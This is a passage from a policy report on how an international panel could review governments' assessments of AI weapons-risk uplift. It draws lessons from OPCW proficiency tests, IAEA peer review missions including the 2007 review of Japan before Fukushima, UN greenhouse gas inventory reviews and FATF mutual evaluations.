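The organiser has to decide beforehand how close to the true value a measurement should be. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a 60% success rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so about 95% of sound measurements would fall within 10 points of the truth. Institute 2's result is almost four standard errors too low. Its testers noticed the ability, but a government relying on them would underestimate a dangerous model. Scaling up all of Institute 2's results could not correct for this, because the shortfall would probably differ from model to model.

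Institute 3 made the most serious mistake for weapons risk, because in a real assessment it would have called the model safe. Institute 4 came closer than Institute 2 to the true figure for the reference model, but without the blank, no one would have seen that its method inflates scores. Failing it outright, as the OPCW would, may be too harsh. A false alarm about a model wastes money and could keep a useful product off the market, but missing a real ability could be far worse. A fairer rule might fail any institute that misses the ability entirely and deduct points for a false positive. Institute 5 is in the same position as the Hungarian laboratory.

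With only one hidden ability per round, results would depend too much on luck. An institute that finds 90% of such abilities would have a 73% chance of finding all those planted over three rounds, and one that finds 98% would have a 94% chance. The OPCW's 21 chemicals separate good laboratories from fair ones much better, so the organiser should plant several abilities of varying difficulty in each round.

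### Problems with the design

The organiser of a proficiency test knows only how well the reference model performed when the organiser tried to elicit its best performance, whereas a chemist preparing a test sample can weigh out its contents. If an institute reports 75% where the organiser found 60%, the institute may have marked too generously, or it may be better at elicitation. The organiser could usually tell which from the logs, and might have to raise its own figure if the institute's elicitation was better.

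No such figure exists for a real model. The test also covers only elicitation and measurement, so an institute could pass every round and still compare a real model with the wrong alternative, or set tasks that have little to do with building a weapon. Reviewers would have to find those faults by reading the assessment.

A planted ability is probably easier to find than a natural one. The institute knows that the ability exists, roughly what it concerns, and that someone hid it with one of a few familiar methods. A little fine-tuning might reveal it. A natural ability may appear only with good tools and long runs, as in OpenAI's browser test of GPT-6 Astra. Failing the test would therefore be strong evidence of poor elicitation, while passing would be much weaker evidence of good elicitation.

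Chemists have also had trouble making their proficiency tests realistic. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an OPCW-designated laboratory in California, describes an older format in which participants knew which container held the sample and which held the blank, whereas real samples arrived in three unidentified containers. More recently, a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board discussed redesigning the environmental test around the unusual missions that now produce more of the OPCW's samples (*Summary of the Fifth Meeting*, 2025).

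The organiser of an AI test could occasionally use a natural ability instead. A developer might lend an unreleased model, and the institutes would measure how well it does at something harmless, such as repairing programs in an obscure computer language. No one would know the true level, so the best well-documented result would serve as the reference. This would be a lower bound on the model's ability, and it would be misleading if every institute had the same blind spot.

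Institutes may also try harder when they know that someone is grading them. A scientist at Dstl, the British defence laboratory, describes the 15 days of an OPCW test as "a stressful time, working weekends and long hours" in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The reference model would be hard to disguise as an ordinary one, because an institute normally knows which company sent a model and why. The organiser could more easily make institutes declare the staff time and computing they used for the proficiency test and for their latest national assessment. If a team spent 400 hours on the reference model and 60 on a real one, its grade would be a poor guide to the quality of the real assessment.

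Skill also does not guarantee honesty, and the OPCW protects against dishonest laboratories separately. As Bekiroğlu Ataş shows, it gives real samples new codes, sends them to two designated laboratories, and does not publicly disclose which ones it used. A laboratory that wanted to protect its own government might not recognise the sample, and the second laboratory's result could contradict its own. In a national AI assessment, the government's own institute usually knows which model it is testing and what answer the minister would prefer. Good grades in proficiency tests would at least make it harder for a state to blame a badly run assessment on inexperience.

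### What a review panel could do with the grades

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 testing programmes are weak, as in the earlier example of witnessed tests. In 200 of these the testers lack the skill, and in the other 100 they are skilled but were rushed or chose not to use their skill. If unskilled testers pass a proficiency test 20% of the time and skilled ones 95% of the time, then 40 unskilled programmes pass, along with 95 weak but skilled ones and 665 sound ones. About 17% of the programmes that pass are weak, compared with 30% of all programmes.

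These numbers are invented, but the make-up of the remaining 17% should affect how a panel spends its time. Seven in ten of the weak programmes that passed have skilled testers. Requiring three passes in a row would remove nearly all of the weak programmes with unskilled testers, but hardly any of those with skilled ones. If an institute has good grades, the panel should therefore spend less time checking whether its staff know how to elicit a model's abilities, and more on how much time they had, which results they left out and who decided the thresholds. If an institute failed or never entered, the panel should start with the transcripts.

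Proficiency tests could not replace re-running an assessment. They examine a team's work on a different model, perhaps months earlier, and performance changes over time. The Japanese army's chemical school, for example, followed an A in 2023 with two Cs and a B in its next three OPCW tests. Only a re-run would check the number that a government has published. However, one reference model could serve every institute, whereas each re-run needs the right version of a particular model and often the developer's consent. Governments could keep re-runs for the few findings that are both disputed and important, and assign them to two institutes with good recent grades, as the OPCW does with its real samples.

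## The record of IAEA peer review missions

For decades, governments have invited foreign experts to judge their nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organises these visits, called peer review missions, in which officials and engineers from other countries compare a state's arrangements with agreed standards. The visitors read, question and advise but run no tests, so a mission resembles the proposed AI panel more closely than a proficiency test does.

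### Missions and inspections

The IAEA is better known for its safeguards inspections than for its peer reviews. Under a safeguards agreement, a state must account for its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone to weapons. A state that obstructs them breaks a legal obligation. Iran's accusations against the IAEA mostly concern this work, and people who call for an "IAEA for AI" often have the inspectors in mind.

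The IAEA sends a peer review mission only if a state asks for one, and the state may ignore the mission's advice. The IAEA's *Supporting Member States* lists 17 peer review and advisory services. One of them reviews how well a state keeps track of its nuclear material (IAEA, 2021), so a government can ask for advice on the same subject that inspectors have the right to examine.

Three IAEA services are most relevant to the review of AI assessments. An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission examines whether a country's nuclear regulator has the powers, staff and procedures that IAEA standards require. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) visits a nuclear power station and studies how people run it. In 2015, a team spent two weeks at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant reviewing subjects including training, maintenance, emergency planning and preparations for severe accidents.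 An International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) mission reviews protection against theft and sabotage. An AI panel would resemble an IRRS mission when it reads a testing institute's procedures and an OSART when it watches the testers work.

According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, 60 states had hosted 100 IPPAS missions by 2023. Those 60 states were roughly a third of the IAEA's members, after 27 years of missions.

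There seems to be no public figure for the share of recommendations that hosts across all countries have carried out by the time of a follow-up visit. Such a figure could mislead because it would leave out states that never invite the reviewers back. Suppose that 60 of 100 states invite them back and have carried out 80% of their recommendations, while the other 40 never do and have carried out 20%. Follow-up reports would show 80%, but the true share would be 56%. An AI panel could avoid this problem by fixing the date of the follow-up before the first visit.

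### The steps of an IRRS mission

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) documents one mission in detail. Japan asked for the review, and officials discussed its purpose and scope with the IAEA in May 2006. Japan limited the review to the safety of nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection. It also asked the team to examine how its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), informed the public.

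NISA then assessed itself against IAEA standards by answering a questionnaire, and sent the reviewers laws, guides and internal documents. In February 2007, three outside experts and two IAEA staff spent four days in Tokyo checking whether the self-assessment was complete. They drew up a list of policy topics for the main visit and told NISA what further evidence to prepare.

The main team had ten senior regulators from nine countries, including China, South Korea and the United States, under a French leader. For six days in June they interviewed officials, met people from the industry and watched NISA's inspectors at work in a power station. The planners wanted the reviewers to have "sufficient contact with reality", so they arranged meetings with other organisations where the reviewers could confirm what NISA had told them.

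On the last day, the team presented its main conclusions and gave NISA its draft notes, so that NISA could comment before the IAEA issued the final report in December. The report contains recommendations, suggestions (a weaker form of advice), and good practices for other countries to copy. Above each one, the team quoted the paragraph of the IAEA standard that supported it. A government can dispute a reviewer's opinion more easily than a standard it helped to write, but an AI panel would have few such standards to quote.

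Reports now appear faster. A mission to Lithuania ended on 29 May 2026, and *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026), from the Lithuanian regulator VATESI, announced the report on 20 July. A follow-up team should return two to four years after the main mission, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry body. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium’s Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026) reported that a team spent five days in Belgium in March 2026 checking progress on advice from 2023.

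States accept review teams that include experts from countries they distrust. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* describes a team of 20 regulators from 17 countries, including Russia and the United States, who spent 12 days reviewing China's nuclear safety arrangements. But every country with reactors wants its neighbours to avoid accidents, and states may not share a similar interest in a rival's AI tests.

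### What the reviewers told Japan in 2007

Less than four years after the mission to Japan, a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The fuel in three reactors melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The mission's advice and a detailed investigation of the accident are both public, so anyone can check what the reviewers had noticed and what Japan did about it.

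Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, belonged to an economy ministry agency that promoted nuclear power. IAEA standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any body that promotes the technology. The IAEA's 2007 review team concluded that NISA met this requirement, and suggested only that the law could reflect its independence more clearly. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) overstated the team's advice when it reported, after the Fukushima accident, that the IAEA had advised Japan in 2007 to secure the regulator's independence.

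The team had evidence that could have led it to a harsher judgement. It recorded that one of NISA's two main groups of staff moved between the ministry's departments, typically every two or three years. The team worried that NISA would lose expertise this way, but did not raise the more awkward possibility that an official who expected to work next in a department promoting nuclear power might be lenient with the power companies.

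The team had the impression that NISA tended to overrule the companies instead of listening to them, and gave high priority to its suggestion that NISA build franker relations with the industry. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, a commission of Japan's parliament later concluded instead that the companies had lobbied to avoid, weaken or postpone safety measures that threatened plant operations, and that NISA had let some requirements stay voluntary and others be delayed. NISA wanted earthquake checks finished by 2009, but the plant's owner, TEPCO, privately decided to postpone completion until 2016. Both accounts may be partly right, since a regulator can be strict about paperwork and lenient about expensive repairs. The commission had the legal power to demand documents, which peer review teams lack.

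The reviewers were right on some other points. They found that the law let NISA's inspectors inspect only at set times, and recommended access at any time. They found the division of work between NISA and a separate Nuclear Safety Commission confusing, and recommended clarifying it. They also noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than its plants' designs allowed for, because officials considered the plants safe enough already. But they only suggested that NISA continue to develop its approach to such accidents.

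The team's summary lists five high-priority matters, including the roles of the two bodies, staff planning and NISA's management system. It leaves out two of the most important findings, which concern inspectors' access and severe accidents.

### Failure to detect and failure to act

The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published in 2015, drew on about 180 experts from 42 countries. It blames the accident in part on a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable. It concludes that the limited rules on severe accidents contributed to the companies' neglect of the risk. It also found that the 2007 suggestions on them "did not stimulate further efforts". In 2011, inspections were still rigid, and it was not fully clear who could issue binding safety instructions.

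The investigation also found that the safety reviews Japanese plants had to carry out every ten years did not have to re-examine outside hazards such as tsunamis. The 2007 team had missed this gap when it described what the reviews covered and concluded that all important safety elements received regular attention.

| Subject | The team's view in 2007 | What later emerged | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
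| Inspectors' access | Recommended access at any time | Inspections were still rigid in 2011 | To act |
| Roles of the two safety bodies | Recommended clarifying them | Authority was still unclear in 2011 | To act |
| Severe accidents | Noted the lack of rules, suggested further work | Little further work followed | To stress the finding, then to act |
| Ten-yearly safety reviews | Important subjects got regular attention | Companies did not have to re-examine outside hazards | To detect |
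| NISA and the power companies | NISA seemed to overrule them | Companies had lobbied to weaken and delay rules | To detect |
| NISA's independence | Effectively independent | Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator in 2012 | Probably to judge the evidence |

These failures call for different remedies. Better access or tougher questioning might have helped the reviewers find out about the lobbying. Neither would have helped with inspectors' access, because the reviewers had already reached the right conclusion about it and Japan needed a reason to act on it. A follow-up visit might have provided that reason, but none had taken place when an IAEA fact-finding team came to Japan after the accident. Weightman, who led that team, recommended a follow-up in light of the accident.

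Japan might not have prevented the accident even if it had followed the 2007 advice. The reviewers gave no warning about Fukushima's sea defences, and a regulator would have needed time to write rules on severe accidents and get the plants to comply. The 2015 investigation also found that some gaps in TEPCO's planning, such as the assumption that only one reactor at a site would fail at a time, were typical of international practice.

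The IAEA was partly judging its own work in 2015, and it made its earlier advice sound firmer than it was. It credited the 2007 mission with suggesting "the need for regulatory requirements" for severe accidents, but the mission had formally suggested only continued development of a systematic approach. Governments that want to know how well an AI panel performs should ask someone outside the panel to compare its old opinions with later events.

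### The new regulator and the 2016 mission

Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 and invited an IRRS mission to review it in January 2016. The IAEA praised Japan for quickly setting up an independent regulator with greater powers, and for applying lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi accident in its new rules on natural hazards and severe accidents. It also recommended that the regulator recruit more experienced staff.

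The team's leader, Philippe Jamet, who had given the IAEA's closing remarks at the 2007 mission, told reporters that inspectors should be free to go anywhere in any plant at any time. According to Claims Journal (2016), a Japanese regulator who assisted the team acknowledged that the earlier mission had raised the same issue and that Japan had never acted on it.

This time Japan responded. JAIF reports that the regulator reviewed its inspection system and revised several regulations, and that an IAEA team returned in January 2020 to check progress on the 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. Japan hosted another IRRS mission in early 2026. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) shows that the regulator received the mission's report on 6 May and had posted it by 13 May.

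The advice on inspections had hardly changed since 2007, so its quality can't explain why Japan acted on it only after 2016. By then the country had been through the Fukushima disaster, and the new regulator had strong reason to show that it differed from the old one. The follow-up visit probably helped too, but its effect can't be separated from those of the disaster and the change of regulator. Japan had also reorganised nuclear regulation after a radiation leak on a nuclear-powered ship in 1974 and a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999. Accidents seem to have prompted its largest reforms, with peer review at best helping to shape them.

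### How IPPAS teams review secret arrangements

An IPPAS team reviews information that would help a thief or saboteur, much as an AI panel would have to read material that might help an attacker. According to the IAEA, the state must officially request the mission, agree to the terms of reference and accept the team leader. A preparatory visit takes two to five days, and the mission lasts 10 to 14 days. The team first reviews the state's nuclear security laws and regulations, then the security measures in place at facilities and during transport.

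Even a nuclear-armed state has opened some of these arrangements to foreign reviewers. Nuclear Engineering International describes an 11-day mission to the United States in which nine experts reviewed the national system and visited a reactor facility at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, without needing to see any weapons. An AI panel could similarly review an institute's general approach to testing for uplift, then examine one test in detail, as long as the panel, not the state, picked the test.

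The detailed findings normally stay between the host and the IAEA. Since 2016, the IAEA has kept a database of good practices its teams have observed, adding each one only with the host country's permission. Outsiders therefore hear much more about strengths than weaknesses. For instance, when a team returned to Switzerland to check on its 2018 findings, it announced significant progress, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe*. This is encouraging, but outsiders cannot judge from such a general announcement how serious the original problems were.

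This secrecy does little harm to IPPAS, whose main purpose is to help the host improve. An AI panel's opinion would also have to inform other governments, so the public version should give at least the overall judgement and the kinds of weakness the panel found.

### How far voluntary review improves safety

Critics of peer review missions object that states choose when to invite reviewers and what to show them. For example, Japan excluded radiation protection from the 2007 mission, added public information at NISA's request, and received praise for its communication with the public. The Stanley Center's *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (2016) proposed making IPPAS reviews general and sustained, and tying them to national assessments of whether nuclear operators comply with their licences. Regular reviews would at least stop a state from waiting until it had good news before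 inviting reviewers. An AI panel could also set a core list of questions that hosts may add to but not cut.

Another objection is that reviewers may be too polite to their colleagues, especially since they may one day host a review team themselves. The 2007 report is polite. It lists at least 16 good practices and calls Japan's habit of updating its nuclear laws "highly commendable". But the same team also told Japan that its inspectors lacked proper access. Politeness probably did more harm by affecting which findings the report emphasised. Reviewers who want to stay on good terms can mention a serious weakness on page 31 and leave it out of the summary. An AI panel could guard against this by ranking its findings by how much each could change the state's conclusion about uplift.

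A mission's report is not binding, so a government can also do nothing, as Japan did for years about its inspections. Making the advice binding might be worse, however, because fewer states would invite reviewers, and those that did would probably show them less.

The evidence of improvement comes mainly from follow-up missions, such as those to Switzerland and Japan. It is real but limited, because the IAEA's own teams judge the progress, the hosts have chosen to invite them back, and there is no comparable group of countries that received no advice. The record shows that governments let foreign experts in, answer their questions and sometimes change their laws afterwards. It gives much less reason to think that a government will fix an expensive or embarrassing problem just because foreign experts have pointed it out.

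## The record of UN expert reviews of greenhouse gas inventories

IAEA missions mostly judge institutions, whereas an AI panel would have to judge a state's findings. Expert teams already do something similar under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty behind the annual climate summits. Industrialised countries regularly report their greenhouse gas emissions, and foreign experts check the figures without taking their own measurements. The first review guidelines date from 1999 (UNFCCC, 2013). Scientists have also measured some of the same emissions in the air, and their results show errors that remained after the reviews.

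### How a reader can recalculate an inventory

A national inventory estimates how much of each greenhouse gas a country emits. Officials can't measure every source directly, so they calculate most of the total by multiplying activity data by emission factors. Activity data are the amount of an activity that took place, such as the energy power stations got from coal. An emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN scientific body, publishes agreed methods and default factors. Countries with better data can use their own factors, but they have to explain them.

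Suppose a country reports 11.22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal that supplied 200,000 terajoules of energy. A reviewer divides the emissions by the energy and gets 56.1 tonnes per terajoule. Similar countries report about 95, and the IPCC's default for ordinary bituminous coal is 94.6. The reviewer may recognise 56.1 as the default for natural gas, in which case somebody probably copied the wrong row of a table. With the right factor, emissions are 200,000 × 94.6, or 18.92 million tonnes, so the country left out 41% of its emissions from coal.

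An error in the activity data would be much harder to find. If the country used 250,000 terajoules of coal but its statisticians missed a fifth of it, the factor would still be 94.6, and 4.73 million tonnes would be missing from the reported emissions. The reviewer could check international energy statistics, but governments supply most of those figures too.

### From the first checks to the final report

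Under the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*, which states adopted for industrialised countries in 2014, the treaty's secretariat checks each inventory first. Its staff look for missing gases, sources and years. They also compare each country's implied emission factors with those of other countries and with its own earlier figures, to find odd ratios like the one above. A team of experts then reviews the inventory in one of three formats.

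| Format | Where the experts work | How often | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | In their own countries | At most once every three years for each country | Follow up earlier problems, large recalculations and the most important sources |
| Centralised | Together in one place, on up to four inventories | In most other years | Check methods, data and factors across the whole inventory |
| In-country | In the country, with its consent | At least once every five years | Also trace the paper trail from raw data to reported estimate |

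The experts send questions about two weeks before the review week. At the end of that week, they give the country their provisional findings, and the country has two weeks to respond. The team writes a draft within six weeks of the review week. The secretariat then has four weeks to edit it, the country has four to comment, and the team has another four to finish. Including two weeks for publication, the whole process should take 20 weeks. If the country still disagrees with a finding, it can add an explanation in a separate section. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its review.

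If a country doesn't answer the team's questions or supply the necessary data, the team must assume the country broke the reporting rules and must identify the problem in the report. This is stricter than the rule that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for companies, which excuses a refusal with adequate justification. The stricter rule seems fair here because a country with confidential data can hand them over once the team promises to keep them secret. The experts' duty of secrecy continues after their service ends.

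The rules also deal with countries that ignore advice. If a country leaves an important accuracy or completeness problem unresolved through three reviews in a row, the report must include a prominent paragraph saying how many times reviewers have raised it. Japan faced nothing like this after the IAEA's advice on inspectors' access in 2007. An AI panel could easily copy the rule.

### Who the reviewers are

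Governments nominate experts to a roster, and the secretariat chooses each team from it. Experts must pass a competence assessment, even if they skip the training course. The current exams cover reviews under the Paris Agreement, where each country's main submission is a biennial transparency report (BTR). UNFCCC's *BTR Reviewers Training Programme* (2026) offers several exam periods a year and recommends that candidates register for no more than three exams in each.

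Experts may not review their own country, or any country that nominated or funds them. Under the 2014 rules, each team has two leaders, one from an industrialised country and one from outside that group, usually from a developing country. The same team may not review a country twice in a row. The experts serve as individuals and must not make political judgements.

Having two leaders makes it harder for a government to dismiss a critical report as the work of a rival bloc. An AI panel could pair a leader from a state that builds advanced models with one from a state that doesn't. The examinations are also worth copying, since rank and formal training were poor predictors of who reviewed well at medical journals. But governments keep some influence over who reviews, because they can keep an awkward expert off every team by never nominating them, and most industrialised countries have to pay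 for their own experts to take part.

### Adjustments, and the case of Greece

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, gave industrialised countries binding emission limits and let them trade allowances. Errors in an inventory could now be worth money, so reviewers received more power. If a team found that a country had left out a source or miscalculated the emissions from one, the team first asked the country to correct the figure. If the country didn't, the team could calculate a replacement, called an adjustment.

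Review teams deliberately set adjustments to the country's disadvantage. In the coal example, the team might multiply the correct 18.92 million tonnes by an illustrative safety factor of 1.02 and count 19.3 million against the country's limit. For the base year, the team would choose a low estimate, because the limit was calculated from that year's emissions and an inflated figure would have loosened it. Countries therefore had good reason to correct their own mistakes first. Disputes over adjustments went to the enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee, which could also suspend a country from emissions trading if reviewers had found more general problems.

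Greece lost its trading rights this way in 2008. A review team had visited Athens in April 2007, partly to check whether Greece had a reliable system for producing its inventory. *National System Greece* (Filliger 2008), a presentation by the team's expert on that system, notes that Greece's report described the system "as it was until this week". A team working only from the report could have approved arrangements that no longer existed.

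The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* lists the remaining problems as maintaining the institutional arrangements, the competence of staff and the capacity to finish on time. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee issued its *Final Decision* (2008) on 17 April, six weeks after a preliminary finding against Greece. The case had reached a senior level of government by then, and Greece pointed out in its written reply that its deputy environment minister had attended the hearing.

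In October, Greece applied for reinstatement with a new expert review of its inventories, and the committee restored its rights in November. According to IISD, a sustainability institute that reports on UN negotiations, a later review team found that the 2009 inventory was significantly better than the 2008 one, mostly because of earlier reviewers' recommendations.

Greece regained its trading rights within seven months, far sooner than Japan changed its inspection rules. The threat to those rights probably explains some of the difference, although reorganising an inventory office is also easier than changing how a country inspects its nuclear plants. Such penalties work only on states that stay in the system. Canada, which was on course to miss its Kyoto limit, announced in 2011 that it would leave the Protocol. A state could leave a voluntary AI panel even more easily.

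### The softer review under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement brought developing countries into a common reporting system with a gentler review. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity* describes the reviews as facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive. Reviewers cannot adjust a country's figures, but they can make a "recommendation" on something the rules require or an "encouragement" on something the rules advise.

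Review teams' instructions are very detailed. If a country uses the simplest method for an important source and documents that it lacks the resources for a better one, UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025) tells the team only to encourage an improvement. Developing countries that need flexibility may submit emissions figures that are three years old instead of two, so the team may object only if the latest figures are older than that.

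Some governments set climate targets that apply only under certain conditions, such as receiving foreign finance. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) says that reviewers should leave it to the country to judge whether those conditions have been met. A state might likewise demand that reviewers of its AI weapons-risk assessment not assess its intelligence about who wants to build a weapon. If they agreed, they would have to accept that intelligence as given, even though the whole assessment might depend on it.

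The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee too, but it is still working out what counts as "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reporting. Even when it finds them, it needs the country's consent to take up the case.

The first reports were due at the end of 2024. By June 2026, countries had submitted 133, and technical expert review (TER) teams had reviewed 82 and scheduled reviews of another 37 (Jean, *TER implementation and outlook*, 2026). This is a high rate of participation for a system with no real penalties. However, UN Climate Change acknowledges in *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026) that teams' review practices had differed, particularly on countries' progress towards their targets. Lead reviewers agreed guidance on eight disputed issues in May 2026 and left two others unresolved.

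### Too few reviewers with time to spare

The secretariat struggled to fill the teams. UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) counts 44 teams and 335 expert participations by the end of September 2025, or between seven and eight experts per team. It reports that a growing number of experts nominated by developed countries were declining to take part because of limited funding and other professional commitments, which made it harder for the secretariat to meet the rules on team composition.

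Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) put the number of certified experts at 1,700, but getting their time was difficult. Someone who knows enough to review a foreign inventory may well have to help compile their own country's. In May 2026, the lead reviewers asked governments to release experts from their domestic duties for the entire review, including preparation and report writing. They also wanted more hands-on training for new reviewers, to close the gap between the course and the actual work. Neither money nor experts will be easier to find as the United States withdraws from climate bodies.

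The secretariat has tried to save money. Jean's *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews* describes giving priority to reviewers from the same region as the country under review, which cuts travel time and costs. In May 2026, reviewers examined the reports of Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda together in Kigali. Most of the next round will consist of centralised and desk reviews. That is understandable, but with fewer visits, reviewers will have fewer chances to learn the kind of thing they learned in Athens.

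An AI panel would probably face a worse shortage. If it reviewed ten states' assessments of five models a year, with eight experts each spending four weeks on every assessment, it would need 1,600 weeks of expert work, equivalent to about 35 people working full time. Governments already compete with companies for staff in this field. The panel could reduce the work by reviewing several states' assessments of the same model together. It would also need a common fund to pay its reviewers, or rich states could leave it short of experts by cutting their travel budgets.

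### What measurements of the air revealed

A country can follow every rule and still produce an inaccurate inventory. To check one independently, scientists measure a gas at monitoring stations or from aircraft, then use wind data to estimate how much different areas emitted.

Fluorinated gases are particularly suitable for this because industry produces nearly all of them, so natural sources barely affect the result. HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, traps more than 10,000 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. In *Evidence for under-reported western European emissions of the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23*, Keller and colleagues (2011) used measurements from a Swiss mountain and the Irish coast to estimate western Europe's emissions at 60% to 140% above the official total, and Italy's at ten or more times what Italy had reported. Very few factories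 emit this gas, so an inaccurate figure for one can badly distort a national estimate.

In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez and colleagues (2018) estimated that the industry emitted about 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, around 60% more than the official American inventory. They relied mainly on measurements at oil and gas sites and checked their results against aircraft data. They suspected that the official methods missed gas released when equipment was not working normally.

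An inventory can be calculated correctly and still understate emissions if engineers measure too few wells. Suppose 95% of wells leak 1 kilogram an hour and the other 5% leak 50, so the true average is 3.45 kilograms. Engineers who measure ten wells at random have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding no large leak, and will then report an emission factor of 1. A reviewer who checks the multiplication of that factor by the number of wells will find it correct. Testers who try an AI model only a few times can miss rare successes in the same way.

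Some reporting errors bring no benefit to the country that makes them. *Re-Evaluation of the UK's HFC-134a Emissions Inventory Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Say et al., 2016) concluded that Britain had been reporting more emissions of the refrigerant HFC-134a than it produced, and pointed to the inventory's assumptions about car air conditioning. Britain gained nothing from the overestimate, so it was most likely an honest mistake.

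It can also be hard to tell whose inventory is wrong. Sulphur hexafluoride, a gas used in electrical equipment, stays in the air for centuries, so scientists can estimate global emissions from its build-up. In *The global SF6 source inferred from long-term high precision atmospheric measurements*, Levin and colleagues (2010) found that industrialised countries had reported less than a third of the world's emissions over the previous decade. They suspected that those countries had seriously under-reported their emissions. But developing countries did not have to submit annual inventories, so a global total could not show how much of the unreported gas came from them.

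The atmospheric estimates have errors of their own, especially for methane, which also comes from wetlands. They cover only some gases and places, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all errors the reviewers missed. But they do show that large errors can persist in inventories that experts regularly review, even though the methods are public and reviewers can repeat the arithmetic.

### What an AI panel could copy

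Most of the procedure would transfer easily, including the roster, the examinations, the timetable and the country's right of reply. The secretariat's search for unusual ratios would transfer partly. If four states test the same model with the same questions and report scores of 52%, 49%, 55% and 18%, the panel should ask the fourth state how it elicited the model's abilities, but the other three could also be wrong if they all overlooked the same thing.

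AI testing, however, has no equivalent of an agreed emission factor. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a question set into a novice's chance of succeeding in a laboratory, and the trials by Zhang and by Hong and colleagues suggest that the relationship is far from simple. The panel therefore could not calculate an adjustment to replace a state's estimate of uplift. It could still apply the cautious principle behind adjustments by treating uplift as unresolved until the state supplies better evidence.

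Weapons-risk assessments also have no equivalent of the atmospheric measurements that can be used to check greenhouse gas inventories. Public use of a model can reveal ordinary abilities that testers missed, but attacks with biological or nuclear weapons are too rare to provide a similar check. Suppose a model doubled the annual chance of such an attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of ten years without one would fall only from 90% to 82%, so a decade without an attack would be very weak evidence of whether the assessment had been right. The panel would have to rely on planted errors and proficiency tests instead.

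## The record of FATF mutual evaluations and grey-listing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gives each country it reviews 51 public ratings and puts some of those that do badly on its grey list. By contrast, UN climate reviewers list a country's problems without grading it, and the IAEA's peer review missions give advice without ratings. The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also fights the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It cannot fine a government or block a payment, but banks around the world read its lists, so a bad evaluation can cost a country money.

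### How an evaluation works

The FATF calls its reviews mutual evaluations because member states assess one another. Under the procedures in FATF (2024), the country under review and the FATF's staff agree on a timetable at least 18 months before members discuss the report. The FATF then chooses five or six assessors, mostly from member governments, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. The assessors must pass a training course and disclose conflicts of interest. Every member must supply a minimum number of experts in each round, and will have to pay for any shortfall when the current round ends in 2031. The climate secretariat has no such rule and struggles to fill its teams.

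Seven months before the assessors' visit, the FATF asks other governments how well the country under review has cooperated with them, for example when they needed evidence for a prosecution. The country sees their comments and can reply. The assessors try to agree with the country on which subjects to examine most closely, but they have the final say. Japan, by contrast, could exclude radiation protection from the 2007 review of its nuclear regulation.

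The assessors review the country's laws from documents before they visit. They judge whether the country meets each criterion fully, mostly, partly or not at all, and count only laws that will be in force by the end of the visit. The visit usually takes 13 to 16 working days and deals mainly with whether the system works in practice. The assessors can ask to meet bankers or other private witnesses alone if having officials present might make them less open.

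At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary, the meeting of all members that adopts the report. The country comments on two drafts. Three outside reviewers, from different countries than the assessors, read the second draft with the supporting documents and check whether the analysis justifies the ratings. Their job is almost exactly that of an AI review panel, which would also judge another team's assessment without repeating it. They cannot change the report, but the assessors must respond to their substantive comments.

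The plenary spends three or four hours on each report and can change it only by consensus. A country that wants a better rating therefore has to persuade the other members to agree, or at least not to object. The FATF's president then sends the responsible minister a short list of the most important reforms, and other members' experts later check whether the country has made them.

### Good laws and poor results

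The FATF publishes 40 recommendations, which describe the laws and institutions a country should have. Assessors rate technical compliance with each one as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant (Kida and Paetzold, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, 2021). They also rate effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 outcomes, which cover what the system achieves, such as whether the authorities catch and punish money launderers.

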